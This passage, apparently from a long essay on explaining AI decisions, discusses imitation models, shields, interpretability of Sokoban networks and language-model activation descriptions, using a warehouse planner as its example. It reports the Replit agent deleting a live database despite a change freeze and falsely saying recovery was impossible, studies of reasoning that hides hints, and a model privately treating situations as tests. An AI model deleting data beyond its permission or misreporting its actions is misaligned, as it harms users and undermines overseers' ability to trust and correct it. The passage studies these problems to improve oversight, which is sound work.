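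Mehmeti and colleagues call their experiment preliminary. The simulated aircraft avoided the zone, but the bars cannot show how. No controllers took part, so the study also cannot show whether the bars would help a controller. A better experiment would train the planner with the zone in many different places, then move the zone and see whether the route changed.

### Copies that fail on the exceptions

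Researchers usually judge an imitation model, such as a decision tree, by the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the original policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) both use this measure. The measure is an average, so common situations dominate it.

Suppose the depot's planner makes 10,000 decisions, of which a rule flags 100. A tree that matches the planner on 99% of the unflagged decisions but only half of the flagged ones matches it on 98.5% overall. The reviewer sees only the flagged decisions, and when those are choices between two aisles, the tree predicts the planner's choice no better than random guessing.

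Small mismatches can also add up. If a decision tree matches the planner on 98% of steps and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of matching the planner for all of a 50-step trip. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree copied a neural network that balanced a pole on a moving cart. On recorded situations, the tree reproduced the network's smooth pushes in coarse steps. When it controlled the cart itself, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right. *ORCAID* (2026) suggests that, in a similar balancing task, small differences in an imitation's actions can greatly affect stability.

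Rare situations are difficult for a copy because it has few examples of them to learn from. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026), a model of fluid flow trained on random actions could not predict a flow pattern that seldom appeared in its data, although a controller later needed to reach that pattern. The model imitated the fluid rather than a policy, so this is only indirect evidence about decision trees. None of these laboratory tasks can show how often a copy of a warehouse planner would fail on flagged routes.

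The depot could measure that by reporting agreement on flagged decisions separately. It could also add more of these decisions to the tree's training data, much as Dmitruka and Freivalds trained their tree only on heavily loaded grids.

### Future steps and other vehicles

A planner's reason for an action may lie several steps ahead. The longer aisle's original score of −6 could represent 60 seconds of steady driving, or 40 seconds of driving and a 20-second wait at the door. The score doesn't show which the planner expected. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proved that when several plans are equally good, no method can reliably recover the expected future from Q-values alone.

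One solution is to record the planner's expectations during training. Whenever the planner updates a Q-value, it also updates a table of how often it expects to reach each situation. Multiplying each expected number of visits by that situation's reward and adding the results gives the Q-value again. The match is exact when the planner stores its Q-values in a table, but it is not guaranteed when the planner uses a neural network.

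Simulating the future afterwards shows what is likely to happen rather than what the planner learned to expect, so it can't replace an explanation based on those learned expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack program on a small, fixed set of experiences, and it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its risk of going bust. A simulation would have given the correct odds and hidden the mistake.

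Explanations are harder still when several vehicles affect the same decision. Suppose vehicles 4 and 9 are both blocking the short aisle. A method that removes one vehicle at a time from the planner's input would rate each as irrelevant, because the other still blocks the aisle. Engineers have to remove both at once to find the reason. Similarly, drying the floor would not have prevented vehicle 12's collision unless the load had also been lighter.

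The other vehicles' behaviour can also change after training. The planner may have learned to predict that vehicle 4 will give way at the side bay. If an update stops vehicle 4 from doing so, an explanation of vehicle 7's route could accurately describe that prediction even though it is now wrong.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many AI agents built on language models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers test that reasoning by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning does not mention the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

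*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Anthropic that tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some types of hint, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time. A follow-up with 12 openly available models found that they acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in the answers that users see. A depot that logs only an agent's final message could therefore lose important evidence.

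Results from other studies vary. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites one in which reasoning models were considerably more faithful than models without such training, though it used only one type of hint. Another study it cites found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use as well. These tests mostly involved quiz questions and older models, so they cannot show how often an agent that books loading doors today would give unfaithful reasoning. But an investigator should not assume that a factor had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

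*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, and the model must have needed it to reach that answer. A model that picks an answer straight from the prompt and then writes a matching argument can meet the first condition but not the second. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step.

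### Replit's agent and the lost database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to freeze all changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent said that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A rollback restored the data, but in posts quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

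The agent's statements need different kinds of evidence. Logs can confirm that it deleted the database, but not that it panicked. People often give panic as an excuse, so a model trained on human writing can produce the same excuse whatever caused the deletion. The claim about recovery was false and fairly easy to check, since The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes "any database changes".

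Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases protect customers even if the agent's explanations are wrong.

### Testing an explanation

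An imperfect explanation can still help engineers decide where to look. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm when people use them to explore data or debug software. *XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement between methods as a source of insight into a model, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency systematically to study what agents attend to. These are good reasons for engineers and investigators to use explanations as hypotheses, but they don't justify showing untested explanations to a reviewer who has half a minute.

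Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each explanation into a claim that could turn out to be false, by stating what the program has learned and what it will therefore do. The depot's congestion message becomes "The planner avoids the short aisle because vehicles are queueing there, so it will use that aisle when the queue is gone." Engineers can replay the decision with the stored planner and change the traffic and the clock separately. They might get these results:

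| | Clock at 11:00 | Clock at 11:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Longer aisle | Short aisle |
| Short aisle empty | Longer aisle | Short aisle |

The choice depends on the clock, not the traffic, so the congestion message is false. If the engineers had changed only the traffic, they would have learned that the message was false but not what the choice depended on.

The altered situations must be realistic. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead of blurring parts of the picture, because a network may respond unpredictably to images unlike any the game could produce. In the depot, engineers who delete vehicle 4 from the aisle should also delete it from the list of vehicles waiting for the door.

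*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a broader version of this test. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the program's performance drops. They then remove the other inputs, which should make little difference. The test helps compare explanation methods, but a method that does well on average can still explain a particular route incorrectly.

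Engineers should also use the explanation to predict decisions they have not yet seen. They need to write down the predictions before looking at the planner's choices, then compare their accuracy with that of a simple guess. If the planner picks the longer aisle for 90% of flagged vehicles, an explanation that predicts 90% of its choices is no more accurate than guessing the longer aisle every time. Even an explanation that predicts 100 new exceptions without a mistake could have a true error rate of about 3%.

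The one-in-three threshold in vehicle 7's notice is a more exact prediction, and engineers can test it by replaying the decision twice, with the chance of a queue set to 36% and then to 30%. If the planner picks the longer aisle both times, the notice is wrong.

The reviewer has no time to test explanations, so the depot has to test each type of message before it appears on the screen. It also has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the planner, because retraining may make a previously faithful message false.

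## Can the planner itself be made easier to understand?

A separate program produces the depot's explanations, so the depot has to retest them after every retraining. It could avoid much of that work if the explanations came from the planner's own workings. Engineers could use a planner simple enough to read, put a readable check between a learned planner and the vehicles, or learn to read the trained network directly.

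### The case for readable planners

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation could replace the model if the two agreed in every case. Otherwise the explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when.

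Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as age, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. Rudin expected this to be common, because when many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

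Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. A milder version would have companies report how well their best readable model performs. The depot's manager could use that figure to decide whether routes that reviewers and investigators can trace are worth the extra travel time. Suppose trips average 63 seconds with a readable planner and 60 with the learned one. At 10,000 trips a day, the readable planner would add about eight hours of vehicle time daily.

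One objection is that simple kinds of model become unreadable as they grow. Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree that applies ten yes-or-no tests before each decision can have 1,024 endpoints. A reviewer could follow the path to one of them but couldn't keep the whole tree in mind.

The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that proven reliability matters more than an explanation. His argument is persuasive when future cases resemble those already tested. But exceptions are often unusual, so a planner's average record is a weaker guide to them.

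In an experiment on apartment prices, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could better predict what a model would do when they could see its workings and it used few inputs. But people who could see the workings were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A readable planner might therefore help the depot's investigators more than its reviewers.

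Making a planner readable affects its performance differently across control tasks. Dmitruka and Freivalds' small decision tree kept a simulated power grid running more often than the neural network it copied, while another tree made a balancing cart jerk left and right. In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues generated readable programs that drove a simulated racing car more slowly than a neural network did, but more smoothly. These few simulations suggest that readable planners may be better at choosing between separate options than at continuous steering. The depot's planner chooses between two separate aisles, so the depot has good reason to try a readable one.

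### Hawk's second exam

Readable rules can also make a planner easier to repair. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule-based agent Hawk and the optimiser Falcon against the standards of a five-month course for new British controllers. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises. The exam was three hidden half-hour simulations. Instructors wrote a report on each simulation, and an assessor then graded the agents on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

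In January 2025, Hawk failed in all four areas and Falcon passed only coordination. According to the reports on Hawk, its short-term plans did not always account for the overall situation, and three aircraft left the sector at the wrong height. The developers changed Hawk's logic to identify conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give priority to exit heights. In August, Hawk passed in every area except safety.

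With a trained policy, engineers would have had to turn the same comments into a new reward or new training examples, then check what else had changed. However, Carvell and colleagues did not report a second exam for Falcon, and neither agent is a learned planner. So their results can't show how much time readable rules save or how much they reduce performance.

The safety grades show that a readable planner can still fall short. Neither agent let aircraft lose the required separation, but the instructors teach controllers to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that remain safe even without further instructions. They found six cases in which Hawk failed to do this, and one unsafe clearance.

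These grades depend on judgement, so Carvell and colleagues also had at least seven instructors score each of 19 recorded runs by agents and human trainees. Agreement among the instructors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they were about as consistent when scoring agents as trainees.

### Simulating a plan before accepting it

To ensure separation, a planner has to check what could go wrong after each clearance. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another Project Bluebird agent, which does this with a simulator. Mallard is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes. If two lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and each aircraft stays within 1 nautical mile of its lane's centre, the aircraft remain at least 5 nautical miles apart, the required minimum.

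Mallard works through these steps every few seconds:

1. It gives each aircraft its most efficient plan, ignoring other traffic.
2. It simulates the next hour, including changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.
3. It takes the earliest predicted conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's headings, relative speeds and whether they are climbing or descending.
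4. It tries manoeuvres from a ranked list written by experts. Moving both aircraft to side lanes comes first, then having one descend, then having one climb.
5. It simulates the whole sector again after each change. If another conflict appears, it tries to resolve that too, making up to three changes in a row before it goes back and tries something else.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a controller.

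Mallard can make up to three changes to a plan. With five manoeuvres available for each conflict, it might have to test 155 altered plans (5 + 25 + 125). The limit keeps the search manageable, but Mallard may miss a safe plan that needs four changes.

The design records each conflict, its class, the chosen manoeuvre and the resulting changes, and instructors could replay this history step by step. Controllers on duty would see only the planned paths, clearances and any alerts, but could ask for the reasons. This resembles the depot's approach of showing a brief notice and giving detail on request.

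So far, the evidence for Mallard is limited. Controllers and instructors who reviewed examples thought its logic broadly matched their own. In early tests on a few simple scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues have not yet tested whether the displays help controllers, and Mallard has not taken the full exam that Hawk and Falcon took.

### Does a check explain the choice?

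Mallard's manoeuvres come from a written list, so people can read both the proposal and the check. The depot could instead let its learned planner propose routes and have a simulator accept or reject them. Reinforcement learning researchers often call such a check a shield.

Suppose the planner proposes the longer aisle for vehicle 12, and the simulator tests whether it could stop if another vehicle came out of the side bay. Vehicle 12 would have four metres to stop, but with a heavy load it needs five, even on a dry floor. The check rejects the route and prints "Needs 5 metres to stop, has 4". This reason is faithful because that comparison produced the rejection.

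The reason for accepting a route explains less. If the check approves the short aisle because vehicle 12 can stop in time at every junction, the same may be true of several other routes. The system selects a route by this rule:

choice = the first route in the planner's ranking that passes the check

A full explanation therefore has to cover why any higher-ranked routes failed, why the selected one passed, and why the planner ranked it above the rest. Mallard can supply all three. A controller who asks why an aircraft is descending rather than climbing can learn that descending comes first on the list and passed the check. Climbing might have been better, but Mallard never tried it. With a learned ranking, the check can show only that the route was permissible, not why the planner ranked it above other permissible routes.

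A reviewer mainly has to decide whether a route is acceptable, so the check's reason is often enough. It would not satisfy the loader who keeps getting the heaviest consignments, because a check could confirm that every consignment was below the legal weight limit without explaining why the planner kept choosing the same person.

The check also depends on accurate and complete data. If the stock database had the wrong weight for vehicle 12's load, the simulator could use the light-load stopping distance and approve the longer aisle. Even with the correct weight, a simulator without floor data would approve a lightly loaded vehicle that needed five metres to stop on a wet floor. A reviewer who saw "Safety check passed" might be less likely to open the camera, so the message should list the conditions the check covered.

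### Finding a plan inside a network

If the depot keeps a learned planner, its engineers could also try to work out how the network makes its decisions. Researchers have made the most progress with small networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. These networks learned to play through reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether one of them nevertheless planned ahead.

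They looked at its activations, the numbers a network calculates between receiving an input and choosing an action. Each layer had 32 activations for every square of the board. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, used these to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. It calculated a score for each answer *k* and picked the highest:

score of k = w_k · g

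Here *g* is the list of 32 activations and *w_k* is a list of weights that the probe learned from 3,000 games. A second set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter each square. Both sets did far better than probes that received only the board, which suggests the network had already computed much of the player's future route.

The probes could still have found patterns that had no effect on the network's moves. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the activations by adding the weights for a different answer:

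new g = g + w_k

Editing the decoded plans showed that they influenced what the network did. On 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, the researchers added the numbers for "never" to squares on the short route and those for a direction at the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random numbers of similar size. Making the network push a box the long way was harder. It worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random numbers.

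A map of box movements is still an incomplete plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that it leaves out the order in which the player will move the boxes and how the player will reach the next box. Researchers need further probes to find both. A similar map of the depot might show vehicle 7's route but not that it would wait for vehicle 4 first.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read much of a similar network's plan without probes. The network had 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the board. In 59 of them, high values marked planned movements. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel meant the network planned to push a box right from that square. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of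 levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They could change the network's next move more than 98% of the time by editing the channels that held it.

They also found that the network planned by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hit a wall, a negative value spread back along it and cancelled the last few steps, which let another path emerge. If two paths competed, the stronger one suppressed the other.

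Taufeeque and colleagues found that shorter paths usually won because they connected a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The path values did not represent length. Training had penalised every step, so an engineer might assume from the reward that the network compared route lengths. That explanation would have predicted most choices correctly but been unfaithful to how the network made them.

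Doing this at the depot would be much harder. A standard Sokoban puzzle has four boxes on an eight-by-eight board, the network receives the whole board as input, and each move has only one possible result. The network's activations were also arranged like the board, so the researchers knew where in the network to look. Even then, they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The depot's planner must handle many moving vehicles and uncertain queues. It may also have no plan to decode, if it has only learned to pick the longer aisle at certain times of day.

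### Translating a language model's activity into text

The depot's agent for booking loading doors, by contrast, runs on a language model, which is far larger than the Sokoban networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained why Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to describe a model's mechanisms completely. Complete accounts had proved difficult, and the company needed results that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

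In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the common view that networks are hard to understand because they store several unrelated ideas in the same neuron, which researchers have to train a second model to separate. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an early image model raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. If the same holds for language models, they could become much easier to interpret. An investigator would still have to find out how the neurons combined to produce a particular decision.

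Lindsey also says this is urgent because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Investigators who rely on written reasoning could therefore miss more of what led to an incident.

Translating activations into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives a set of activations, *h*, and describes it in words. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the error:

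error = distance between h and reconstruct(describe(h))

This does not directly reward true descriptions. The second copy could learn to get the right numbers from a misleading phrase, as long as the first copy used that phrase consistently. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods, as investigators should too.

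An investigator of the false tip to the Philadelphia police might use the descriptions to look for signs that Claude had treated the site as part of a test. They could then change the prompt to make clear that the site was real and see whether Claude still submitted the form. Another tool, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, could provide a partial cross-check. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from an improved version of this method.

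Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models already use tools that translate activations into descriptions, but Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can be useful even if some of its descriptions are wrong, provided someone checks its alerts, but the depot's reviewer has no time to do that.

### Choosing for the depot

| Approach | What a reviewer gets | What an investigator gets |
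|---|---|---|
| Readable planner | The rule or comparison that selected the route | Every step of the decision, and rules to change and rerun |
| Learned planner with a check | Whether the route passed, and why others failed | The check's inputs and assumptions, but not the reason for the ranking |
| Reading the network | Perhaps a forecast of the next moves | Possible causes to test by editing activations or inputs |

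The depot should try a readable planner first, because choosing between two aisles may need only a few rules. If that slows the fleet too much, the depot could keep the learned planner and add a stopping-distance check, which would give reviewers the actual reason for each rejection. Interpreting the learned planner's neural network is better suited to investigations, where engineers have time to test what they find.

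The depot can also store a printed rule or a failed check in its decision record, because a reader can follow either one without seeing the rest of the system. To interpret a network, however, an investigator needs the archived model or the activations it produced, and the depot may have neither if the booking agent runs on another company's servers.
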